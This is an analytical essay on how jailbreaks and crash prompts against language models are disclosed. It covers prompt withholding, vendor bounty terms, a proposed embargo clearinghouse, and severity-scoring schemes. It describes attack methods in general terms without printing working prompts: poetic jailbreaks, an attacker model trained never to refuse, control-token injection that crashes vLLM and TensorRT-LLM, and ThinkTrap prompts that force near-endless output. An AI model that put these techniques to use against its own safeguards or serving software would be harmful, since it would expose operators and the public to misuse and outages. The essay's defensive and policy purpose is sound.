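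Such a notice is useful only if it conveys how severe the flaw is, and finders have had no common way to express this. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a framework for grading jailbreaks. It covers attempts to get past safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. With a shared scale, a finder can say how severe a jailbreak is without showing it. Because the companies whose products are graded belong to the body that wrote the scale, a grade from an independent assessor would carry more weight than one from the vendor.

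Withholding is also easier to reverse than publishing, because a finder can release a withheld prompt later but nobody can recall it once it is public. For this reason, Maple and colleagues treated each of their release decisions as irreversible and judged their materials by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. They applied this standard category by category, asking among other things whether the content has any lawful purpose and whether attackers are held back by a lack of information or of physical materials. Applied to everything, the standard would justify withholding almost any jailbreak, since someone can nearly always imagine a terrible use for it.

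Maple and colleagues chose different levels of detail even for the gravest subjects. On weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models tested. On child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised them that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and they expect to publish those once they can state the margins of error. Although this example concerns results rather than prompts, it shows that publishing more detail can be safer even when the content is appalling.

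The same reasoning makes the case for withholding much weaker when a prompt can do little harm, such as a jailbreak that produces nothing worse than a rude joke. The case is also weak for a crash prompt that many operators need to test a fix.

### How researchers withhold in practice

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) explains one independent researcher's disclosure choices in unusual detail. Owiredu-Ashley ran 15 automated conversations in which one model tried to get forbidden content out of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2, and four succeeded. He does not publish the exact prompts, arguing that precise templates would help misusers "without commensurate research benefit", but researchers can request them to replicate the work. He also withholds the descriptions of two of his five test objectives, offering summaries to "verified AI safety researchers". He notified none of the three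 vendors, because the general approaches were widely known and he had identified no new technical vulnerability.

That last decision is hard to reconcile with the rest. The vendors did not already have these prompts, so their having them could not be a reason to withhold the prompts from the public. A vendor may also know the general approach and still be unable to stop a particular attack. Three of the four successes came on the first attempt, and all three automated judges gave those answers the maximum score for compliance. Evidently the known approaches still worked, and the vendors might have learned something from the examples. One conversation for each pairing of objective and model is too little to show much about which model is safer, but the results were reason enough to e-mail the vendors.

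Owiredu-Ashley also says he releases the tools behind the experiment, including a large model he trained to write attack prompts without refusing. On the six-step ladder of disclosure, he withholds the fifth step and publishes the sixth. The attacking model ran on four high-end graphics processors in the experiment, so a casual user would struggle to run it, but a well-funded group could produce as many prompts as it liked. This arrangement does little more than stop people from pasting in a ready-made prompt, which may be reasonable if the concern is unskilled misuse.

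*JailBound* (2026) releases its code and overall results but withholds the generated prompts, attack records and trained models. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) does nearly the opposite: it releases a database of attack templates, citing the open science policy of ACM CCS, but encrypts the harmful answers that the attacks produced. The password, intended only for reviewers, is in the paper's appendix, so the encryption protects the answers only while the appendix stays private. Someone who favours withholding would hold back the templates before the answers, because one template can produce many harmful answers.

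Each team makes its own disclosure rules, so it is unsurprising that they disagree. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that cybersecurity has established procedures for disclosing what testers find and that AI red-teaming has no comparable procedures.

The poetry study shows that withholding prompts may conceal little about how an attack works. According to DW, the researchers published no specific examples, for security reasons. Landymore's headline, *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, emphasized that secrecy. Yet the paper's title names the technique. Its lead researcher, Piercosma Bisconti, called the weakness serious, and eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that anyone able to write a few stanzas can exploit it. DW adds that the team's handwritten prompts worked better than its AI-assisted ones, which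 were also quite successful. The hidden text therefore had some value, but readers of the title already had much of what they would need. Other researchers also cannot rerun the 62% result on the same 20 prompts, a problem the JailbreakBench team complained about in jailbreak research generally.

### Ignored reports and closed circles

Critics object that a finder who promises never to publish gives up the only leverage most finders have. *Anthropic* (2026), published in December by the Greek news site iGuRu.gr, reports one such complaint. A researcher says that his jailbreaks of Anthropic's chatbots still work and that the company does not answer his e-mails. He had described the jailbreaks in July with collaborators from the CERT group at the Software Engineering Institute. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, even a finder with respected collaborators can wait months for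 a reply.

The vendor's silence is the embarrassing part of such a complaint, and the finder can document it without publishing the prompt. If the vendor denies the flaw, the finder needs proof, and Maple and colleagues list several private ways to supply it: secure evidence stores, third-party checks and timestamped submissions. A hash, a short string computed from a text, works well here, although it is useless for recognising reworded attacks. The finder publishes the hash of the full report on the day they submit it. An auditor who later receives the report can recompute the hash to confirm that the finder had exactly this text on that date. The hash doesn't prove that the prompt worked, so the auditor or another witness still has to run the prompt before the vendor blocks it.

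A private report can also hurt a vendor badly if it reaches the right people, probably more than most published jailbreaks do. According to Spokes.wiki's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), which summarises reporting by InfoQ, Amazon's security team found a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and took it to the White House, and a government directive then forced the model offline within three days of its launch on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It lost nearly three weeks of sales before restoring access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

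But the case also supports the complaint about connections, since an independent finder cannot expect the White House to listen. Anthropic and the government also disagreed about what the jailbreak showed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had reviewed the report and that the capability shown was "widely available from other models". Anyone who had not seen the report had to take either the company's word or the government's. An independent assessor with the prompt could have tried it on those other models and reported the result.

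Release on request has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Someone has to decide who counts as a verified researcher, and an unknown student will probably fare worse than a professor at a famous university. Fussell expects serious work on attacks to move into invitation-only groups, which he accepts will make the field harder for newcomers to enter. He also expects that companies that relied on public research for their defences will need private partnerships instead. He thinks the gains are substantial, but as a senior figure at IBM he is unlikely to be excluded himself.

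Researchers who withhold prompts could reduce this unfairness by publishing their criteria for access, having someone else apply them, and giving reasons when they refuse. Wider access increases the risk of a leak, even under a confidentiality agreement, because each person who receives a prompt might share it. But far fewer people would see the prompt than if it were published, and a student with a serious replication plan could obtain the same text as a vendor's own staff.

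## The case for a time-limited embargo run by a coordinator

Someone who reports a jailbreak privately may wait months for an answer, and can then do little except publish the prompt or give up. A coordinator would provide another option by taking the prompt, telling every company whose models it works on, and setting a date after which the finder may publish it. This requires companies to be willing to receive reports of jailbreaks, and many are not.

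### Finding someone to tell

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors take reports of flaws. They chose the vendors from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each vendor's reporting channel on bug bounty platforms (services that run reward schemes for people who report flaws), in the standard file where websites publish security contacts, and on the open web. They found no channel for 96 vendors (36%). About 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only an e-mail address or similar contact. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

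These averages are too pessimistic for someone with a jailbreak of a well-known chatbot, because only 8% of the companies that make models had no channel. But a channel may not accept jailbreak reports. Of the eleven vendors whose policies mentioned jailbreaks, three (27%) accepted reports of them, while ten of the fourteen that mentioned prompt injection (71%) accepted it. These counts are small, and the three vendors that explicitly accepted jailbreaks make up about 1% of the whole sample. Most of the others didn't address jailbreaks, which doesn't always mean that they would refuse a report. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has patched a prompt injection although its policy doesn't mention AI flaws. The policies barely cover crash prompts. The nearest category, resource consumption, appeared twice, once as accepted and once as excluded.

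Google's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense for a security team that protects customers from one another, but it leaves out the people whom a jailbroken model might help someone to harm. The second, even if true, explains only why Google might not want to treat each jailbreak as a bug to close, not why it should not want to hear about a serious one. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

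Finders also need to know that a company won't take them to court. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that the promise may not cover jailbreaks, because vendors often exclude them from the programmes it applies to. Trying to draw harmful output from a model also usually breaks the vendor's usage rules.

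When one company builds a product on another company's model, the finder may not know which model is inside, and the company that sells the product may be unable to repair the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's maker or say publicly whose model they use. A coordinator could forward the reports for them if it knew which products depended on which models.

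### The terms on offer

Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS Research and Gleave runs FAR.AI, both non-profit organisations that work on AI safety. Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI have each found universal jailbreaks, so they write from the finder's perspective. They complain of missing reporting channels, open-ended confidentiality agreements and vendors that rate the severity of flaws in their own models, and they suspect that fear of lawsuits makes these problems worse. The terms they describe, as of August 2026, vary considerably between companies and even within one company.

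| Company | Where a jailbreak report can go | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty programme for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The company must accept the finder, who signs a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, for the same weapons | A bounty programme | The same; the finder needs consent to disclose even a resolved jailbreak |
| Anthropic, for cyberattack help from Fable 5 | A programme open to anyone | No confidentiality agreement and no payment; the finder agrees the date of publication with Anthropic |
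| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No promise that Google will act |
| Meta | Not the vulnerability programme, which excludes jailbreaks | None stated |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An e-mail address outside the bounty programme | None stated |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's channels. The feedback button let them label an answer as unsafe but gave them nowhere to describe the method behind it, and they received no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address at SpaceXAI, with screenshots that included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One unanswered e-mail doesn't establish how a company treats reports in general, but a report that serious is a fair test of whether anyone reads them.

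The confidentiality agreements reasonably aim to stop a finder from publishing a dangerous prompt before the company can respond, but they restrict far more than that. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, and Anthropic's weapons programme has no date after which participants may speak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a participant whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model cannot tell whether the agreement allows them to warn that competitor. The jailbreaks that work on the most models may therefore be the ones shared least between companies.

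Anthropic does not give other companies this much control over the flaws it finds in their software. Its policy is to aim to refer a report to an outside coordinator if the software's maintainer has not replied within 15 days, and to publish when the embargo ends. A maintainer who is making progress may get another 14 days but cannot veto publication. Instructions for a nerve agent are more dangerous than most software bugs, which is a good reason to keep the prompt and the output secret, but a weak one to forbid a finder from saying that a jailbreak existed and that the company took five months to block it.

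Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is much closer to the usual practice in software. It was open by early July 2026, when Anthropic restored the model worldwide after a government suspension. Finders may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the weapons programme to outside pressure, since Anthropic badly needed to show the government a credible process. They may be right, though Anthropic could reply that a leaked biological recipe does more lasting damage than a leaked cyberattack. The programme shows that at least one large vendor can run a jailbreak channel without a confidentiality agreement.

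Their point about lawsuits is more speculative. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which would give the company a reason not to acknowledge a report. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later retreated from that support. This is decent evidence that developers worry about liability, but it doesn't show that any of them ignore reports because of it. If some do, a coordinator would help by keeping a dated record of what it sent, because that record would exist even if the company stayed silent.

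### What the coordinator would do

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to immediately adopt confidentiality agreements with exceptions for governments and other affected vendors, and to keep reporting channels open all year. They also want vendors to publish a severity rubric, allow appeals to an independent expert, and regularly share data on jailbreaks. In the longer run, they would give most of this work to an independent clearinghouse, which would process a report as follows.

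1. It takes in reports from users and researchers at any time of year, checks who they are, and has them accept a limited confidentiality agreement.
2. It grades the jailbreak against a standard rubric. Outside specialists check whether the model's output would really help someone to cause harm.
3. It notifies all the affected vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same moment.
4. An embargo gives the vendors a reasonable time to respond. Meanwhile the clearinghouse helps them to share defences, for example by hosting data on which they can train safety classifiers, the separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and outputs.
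5. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder to publish with credit, pays a bounty from the vendors' money, and adds the case to public statistics on the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the time to fix for each model.

The model for this is CERT/CC, which published a notice about jailbreaks in 2025. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave depart from the older practice in wanting confidentiality agreements to keep covering full prompts and harmful outputs. Finders could describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or the end of the embargo. The time limit therefore applies to news of the flaw, not to the prompt. The finder could reach only the second step, perhaps the third, on the six-step ladder of disclosure.

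Their plan is therefore closer to permanent withholding than it first appears. The finder would still benefit a good deal, by getting credit, a date and someone to argue with the vendor. The public would learn how often each model fails and how quickly its maker responds, which is most of what buyers need to judge a product. Researchers who want to rerun an experiment would gain less, because they would need the clearinghouse to lend them the prompt, and the proposal does not provide for that.

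Report counts could mislead because finders go where the rewards and fame are. A popular model with a generous bounty may collect more reports than a more vulnerable model that nobody tests. Time to fix is a fairer comparison, but only if the clearinghouse decides what counts as a fix. Otherwise, a company that blocks one wording within a day would look better than one that spends a month on the underlying weakness.

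Barton-Cooper and Gleave leave open how long the embargo should last. Embargo periods for software are a poor guide for hosted chatbots, because much of that time is for installing patches. A vendor that only has to adjust a safety classifier could manage with far less than CERT/CC's 45 days, but one that has to retrain the model may need more. The clearinghouse could start with a short period and extend it only for a vendor that shows what it has done so far.

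### One form, many recipients

Some of the tools a coordinator would need already exist. Longpre and his co-authors argued in 2025 that the reporting of AI flaws was not streamlined and that reports could not easily pass from one organisation's system to another's. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that grew out of that work. They designed it after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

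The comparison explains why a finder might tell only one company. The forms asked for different things, so a finder whose jailbreak worked on five companies' models had to fill in each one from scratch. They ranged from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's forms, to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Eight of the 12 organisations coordinated with others after receiving a report, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with their competitors.

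FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the finder answers yes to the last question, FLARE-AI directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the finder fills in up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory, and sees only those that earlier answers make relevant. FLARE-AI then produces a report in a format that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download the report and send it themselves, or pick recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases.

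The tool can notify many vendors at once without keeping a central store of reports, but it leaves most of the coordinator's other work undone. It doesn't test whether the prompt works or decide how severe the flaw is, and it can't hold recipients to a date. Participation is voluntary on both sides. Longpre and colleagues improved the form by having security researchers file real flaws through early versions, but they leave it to future work to measure whether reports now arrive more often or lead to quicker repairs. FLARE-AI can also pass a report to CERT/CC if the finder wants someone to manage the embargo.

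Even a report that reaches everyone may omit whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. The vendors and coordinators whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted to know this because it affects how urgently they must act, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included the question.

### Grading a jailbreak

An embargo among several companies needs a common measure of severity, or each company will grade the same report to suit itself. Gleave says that even when FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, reports its findings, the developers listen but dispute their severity and set their own timetable for repairs. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that get models to help with cyberattacks. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported its release on 3 July.

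The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If the score is zero, the grading stops there.
- Breadth measures how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
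- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Graders may raise the calculated level, for instance if the vendor has no prospect of an early fix, but they may not lower it.

Publication affects the discoverability axis. A technique gets the full score if it is already public or very obvious, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a hard-to-find prompt can therefore move the same jailbreak up a level, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Publishing a prompt that anyone could have guessed doesn't change the score.

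This is a sensible way to measure present danger, but it gives a jailbreak a lower grade if the finder keeps quiet. The vendor can then describe the jailbreak as less severe partly because the finder behaved well, and a vendor that tied its payments to the grade would reward finders for publicity. A coordinator could avoid both problems by giving two grades, one for the jailbreak as reported and one for the same jailbreak if the prompt were public. The difference between them would also be a rough estimate of the danger that publication adds.

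Anthropic's worked examples support putting a time limit on secrecy. They include a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used piece of software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would add no capability and be rated level zero. A jailbreak can thus become harmless without being fixed, once other tools can do the same thing. A coordinator could regrade withheld prompts every year and release those that had fallen to the lowest level. It would have to test them on current models first, since an old prompt that still works on a much more capable model could unlock something new.

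0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI that belongs to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, accepts reports about any company's models and scores them differently. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

Here V is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, M the share of tested models, R the share of forbidden subjects it can be adapted to, and F the average quality of the output. A jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with output quality of 80%, scores 6.95. None of the four terms depends on whether the technique is public, so publishing it does not change the score.

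The two scales can rank the same jailbreaks in opposite orders. Suppose a jailbreak works perfectly on every subject, but on only one model from one of the five vendors. 0DIN's formula gives it 6.65, less than the patchier jailbreak in the example. If that model is far more capable than the rest, Anthropic's scale could rank this jailbreak higher. 0DIN's score is useful for deciding how many companies to notify, and Anthropic's is better for deciding how long to keep the prompt from the public. The Frontier Model Forum's newer framework resembles Anthropic's draft. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it also considers scope and how easily someone can deploy the jailbreak.

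0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page also shows what a coordinator's public notices might look like. Each entry gives a severity rating, a score and a few sentences about the jailbreak. These summaries omit the full prompt but name the ploy, which puts them on the third step of the ladder and gives away much of the attack. That may do little harm here, since all ten entries are rated "low" severity, but the format would be a poor choice for a jailbreak at the top of Anthropic's scale.

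### Who would pay

The vendors are the obvious source of money for the bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to pay, and at least some can plainly afford it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary security flaws in November 2026, with a top payment of $172,000 including bonuses. OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports, and says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers develop a fix. The market for jailbreaks is smaller. Piao and colleagues found only 33 bounty programmes with public reward information for AI flaws of any kind, and most of them paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws.

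Rewards matter because a working jailbreak can also be sold elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier argument by Anthropic that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. By that argument, the lack of payment in the Fable 5 programme is a weakness in an otherwise good design. But payment alone doesn't satisfy everyone. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the confidentiality agreement. One wrote that the subject matched their interests but that signing was "a lot to ask".

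A clearinghouse funded by vendors would have an incentive to understate the severity of flaws in their models. The rubric that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would take input from all the leading developers, which increases the risk. A fixed annual fee, set in advance and independent of how many flaws the clearinghouse reports, would weaken the incentive. Public funding would remove it, but a government might then want early access to prompts that help with cyberattacks, for offence as well as defence.

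A coordinator could also fund itself by selling subscribers early access to unpublished reports. Companies that deploy chatbots would have good reason to pay, since they could test their products before an attack became public. But the coordinator would then earn more the longer it kept reports from everyone else. It would also have to make sure no subscriber meant to misuse the prompts, and each new customer would make that harder. Selling detection rules instead of working prompts would reduce the danger, as long as the rules did not reveal too much of the technique.

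### When a vendor does nothing

When a vendor fails to fix a flaw, software coordinators publish it anyway. The threat works because publication embarrasses the vendor and exposes its customers, who then demand a patch. A coordinator that has promised never to release the prompt can threaten only embarrassment. It can announce that a named company was told of a severe jailbreak on a given date, and that three competitors blocked it within the embargo but this company did not. Such a notice might do a lot of damage to a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but a company that advertises its lack of restrictions might not mind.

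Vendors sometimes leave a reported flaw unfixed. Piao and colleagues recall an earlier case in which researchers told several commercial providers of language systems about an attack that used invisible changes to a text's encoding. The researchers got little response, and most of the model providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

Severity grades could reduce the pressure on vendors to fix jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft allows graders to raise the level of a jailbreak that the vendor can't fix soon, and a higher level is a stronger reason to keep the prompt secret. If a coordinator released prompts only when their severity had fallen far enough, a vendor could prolong the secrecy by doing nothing. Under a software deadline, a slow vendor instead faces publication before it is ready. The coordinator can keep some of that pressure by setting a fixed date for its public notice and using the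 grade only to decide when to release the prompt. If a vendor ignores a dangerous jailbreak, the coordinator could also give the full report to a regulator or to the vendor's largest customers, who have more influence over the vendor than the finder does.

### Keeping a secret among competitors

Every company that receives a prompt under embargo also receives a working attack on its competitors' products. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share this kind of information through the Forum, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Companies outside the Forum would need a separate invitation, and some might decline to sign anything.

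Software maintainers have long run embargoes among many parties, and they keep them short. On the Openwall project's mailing lists for open-source security, members may keep a flaw secret for at most 14 days. In April 2026 a maintainer there, Jeremy Stanley, wondered whether secrecy still made sense for flaws that researchers had found with a language model's help, since others could presumably find them the same way. Dahlman (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it depends on how much the discovery cost. A flaw that someone finds with a small model on a home computer is hard to keep secret, while one that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing may stay hidden for some time. Dahlman also advised the list to assume that anyone who receives such material may leak it.

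The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, because the cost of finding one varies enormously between models. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 in each case. Keeping one prompt secret does little to protect a model that anyone can break so cheaply, but much more to protect one that withstood the test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that someone has found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol outside this test, so withstanding it does not make a model unbreakable, but a jailbreak of such a model is probably expensive to find again.

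Unequal safeguards also make it hard to choose one date for everybody. If the embargo ends when the first company has a fix, the other companies' models are still exposed. If it lasts until the slowest company is ready, that company controls what the finder may say about the others. A fixed date avoids both problems, though it sometimes means naming a company that is a week away from a fix. It works fairly well if only the class and effect of the jailbreak are made public on that date. Releasing the working prompt then would be reckless, because people could use it against every company that had not finished its fix. Copies of an open-weight model would remain exposed even longer.

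To limit the number of recipients, the coordinator could test each prompt and tell only the companies whose models it breaks. It would need those companies' permission to test, which they could grant once, when they join. The coordinator would still hold a collection of the most dangerous prompts, and Longpre and colleagues warn that any central collection of unpatched flaws will attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this danger by not storing reports, but an organisation that grades prompts and arranges replications has to store them. It could at least delete each prompt when the case closes, or return it to the finder and keep only a hash that proves which text it graded.

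An embargo is much easier to run for a crash prompt that exploits a bug in widely installed software. One group of maintainers usually writes the fix, so the coordinator may have to trust only a handful of people. CERT/CC already has procedures for such cases, so no new institution is needed. There are too many operators to tell in advance, so they learn of the bug when the maintainers release the patch. The coordinator can publish an advisory that day, hold the prompt back for a few weeks while operators update, and then release it so they can test the fix.

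## Whether crash prompts and jailbreaks can be fixed like software bugs

A "crash prompt" may make the server fail, make the model write almost without end, or leave the service running but turning away legitimate users, and each problem needs a different remedy. Some crash prompts exploit a fault in a few lines of ordinary code, so someone can write, test and release a fix, which gives an embargo a natural end. Others exploit something the model is supposed to do, such as writing long answers or refusing dangerous requests, and are nearly as hard to fix as jailbreaks.

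### When typed text becomes a control symbol

Before a model processes a message, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A few tokens are control symbols, such as one that marks where a user's message begins and one that holds a place for a picture. Only the serving program, which takes in requests and runs the model, is supposed to insert these symbols. But if a user types the characters that spell one, many serving programs treat them as the real symbol. If it is the picture placeholder, the program may look for a picture that nobody sent and fail.

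Ding, Xu and colleagues presented this flaw in *Token Injection* at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025. They compare it to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. A single text-only request stopped vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM took two requests. The first corrupted the program's internal state, and the second crashed the process running on the graphics processor. One running copy of such a program can serve hundreds of people, who all lose access when it crashes.

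The team also looked for an attack worse than an outage, one that could read or alter other users' conversations. They built a tool that sends large numbers of malformed requests, but it found no such attack. They don't rule one out, because they tested only from outside and didn't study the code for this purpose.

Programmers can fix this kind of fault as they would other software bugs. They can make the program check that a picture exists before using it, or have it treat typed control symbols as plain characters. The second fix is more general because it stops the program from confusing typed text with real control symbols. The AI company Hugging Face already offers a setting for this in its software for splitting text. But Ding and colleagues found that almost no open model uses it, and that serving programs failed to start with it switched on.

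The developers of another serving program, hosted on the Chinese platform GitCode, seem to have solved that problem by changing how the program handles typed control symbols. In tests after the change, it started reliably over repeated attempts, kept running when sent malicious requests and still answered normal ones. An engineer can repeat these tests after every later change and get a clear pass or fail.

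### From a report to a repaired server

Ding and colleagues reported the flaw to the affected companies and projects in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had fixed their cloud services, and users of those services didn't need to install anything. Meta replied that an attacker could cut off only themselves. The developers of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own computers, said the flaw was not a vulnerability, which is reasonable if only the program's owner can crash it. Four open-source projects had not responded, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM.

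The team's slides list vLLM as fixed but give no version number. GitLab's advisory of 5 May 2026, *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), lists versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 as affected. Either the earlier fix was incomplete or unreleased, or the slides were wrong. Operators should go by the version number. Version 0.20.0 came out on 27 April 2026, according to *vLLM v0.20.0 ships DeepSeek V4 + PyTorch 2.11 + FlashAttention 4* (2026). The fix therefore took between 239 and 269 days, depending on the day in August when the team sent its report, and Google's 90-day deadline would have expired long before it was released.

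Even then, the release protected only operators who installed it, and they had little reason to hurry. vLLM's release notes cover 752 changes, and the only entry in their security section is about a different flaw. GitLab's advisory followed eight days later. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) shows that the flaw was added to the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws that many companies' scanners rely on, only on 12 May, 15 days after the fix.

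The severity score may have delayed some operators further. The catalogue rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium. That score was calculated for an attacker who has an account, but the catalogue's description says that an attacker needs no login. For an attacker without an account, the standard formula gives 7.5, or high. A company that installs fixes for high-rated flaws first would have given this one too low a priority.

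Upgrading also meant rebuilding and retesting the whole installation, because the new version requires newer releases of several programs that vLLM depends on and changes or removes some settings. When an automated tool suggested version 0.20.0 to Apache Beam, an open-source project for processing data, the project was still on 0.10.1.1. This shows how far behind a well-run project can be, though it doesn't prove that anyone could crash a service through Beam. Ecosyste.ms' *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* lists about 7.4 million downloads of vLLM in a month and 46 software packages that depend on it. The number of installations is much smaller, because automated systems download the same program repeatedly.

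Meanwhile, anyone could obtain the prompt, because the team's slides and the public advisory (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409*) both include it. This helps operators check that an upgrade has worked, but it also gives attackers everything they need to target installations that haven't been upgraded. Only installations that run models able to process images or video and accept text from strangers are at risk. In some of these, according to Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders*, capacity stays reduced until someone restarts the failed process by hand. Operators who can't upgrade immediately can strip control symbols from users' text before it reaches the server, as Ding and colleagues also recommend.

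TensorRT-LLM's users have less information. In May, NVIDIA told them in its *Security Bulletin* (2026) to install version 1.2.1 themselves. Cybersecurity Help's *Unchecked Return Value to NULL Pointer Dereference in TensorRT-LLM* (2026) describes a crash that an attacker can cause through the program's input, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47475* (2026) describes another, published in July. Neither mentions the Black Hat work, so an operator cannot tell from them whether the requests shown at the conference still do damage.

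Fixing one crash doesn't remove the others. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3542* describes a separate flaw in vLLM, confirmed on version 0.17.1, that stops the service for every client until a restart. In July 2026, the University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* announced a tool that finds such faults by sending serving programs many varied, overlapping requests. Its developers found that critical flaws often lie in the serving software rather than the model. This is fairly good news for disclosure, because people know how to repair serving software, though a repair can take eight months.

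### Answers that hardly ever end

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes a full run of the model. A prompt that makes the model reason or write at enormous length can therefore occupy a large share of a server without any program failing, because the server is doing what the user asked.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this does in *ThinkTrap*. Their system automatically searches for prompts that produce very long answers, using only an ordinary customer's access, and it succeeded on all eight services they tested. Finding an effective prompt usually cost between $0.10 and $0.50. They then sent such prompts to a simulated service on a server with several graphics processors, at no more than 5 to 10 requests a minute. The server's output fell to about 1% of its normal rate, and users waited up to 100 times as long for the first word of an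 answer. In one test, memory use doubled and some processes eventually crashed.

Ten requests a minute would not bring down a major chatbot, because a large vendor spreads its traffic over far more machines. A small company that runs its own model on one server is in much more danger. The low price of finding these prompts also weakens the case for keeping any one of them secret, except from people who can't build the search system.

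Length limits help by capping the computation each request can use. Li and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so ten requests a minute could produce at most 40,960 tokens. Lowering the limit to 1,024 would reduce that to 10,240. It would also cut off long programs and essays that legitimate users wanted, and a model that reasons before it answers might reach the limit while still reasoning.

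A quota on the number of requests does very little because the attack stays well below any normal rate limit. A quota on tokens is better suited because it counts what the attacker consumes. Charging by the token has a similar effect, but many people pay a fixed subscription, so the extra output costs them nothing. An attacker can get around either quota by opening several accounts.

Li and colleagues tested two other defences. The first stopped answers that had become repetitive. It helped only a little, because the team's prompts often produced text that did not obviously repeat itself, and it slowed down every answer. The second made requests take turns, with each producing about 1,024 tokens per turn. This kept a single prompt from tying up the processors, but it delayed people who needed long answers. The team concludes that there is no easy fix yet.

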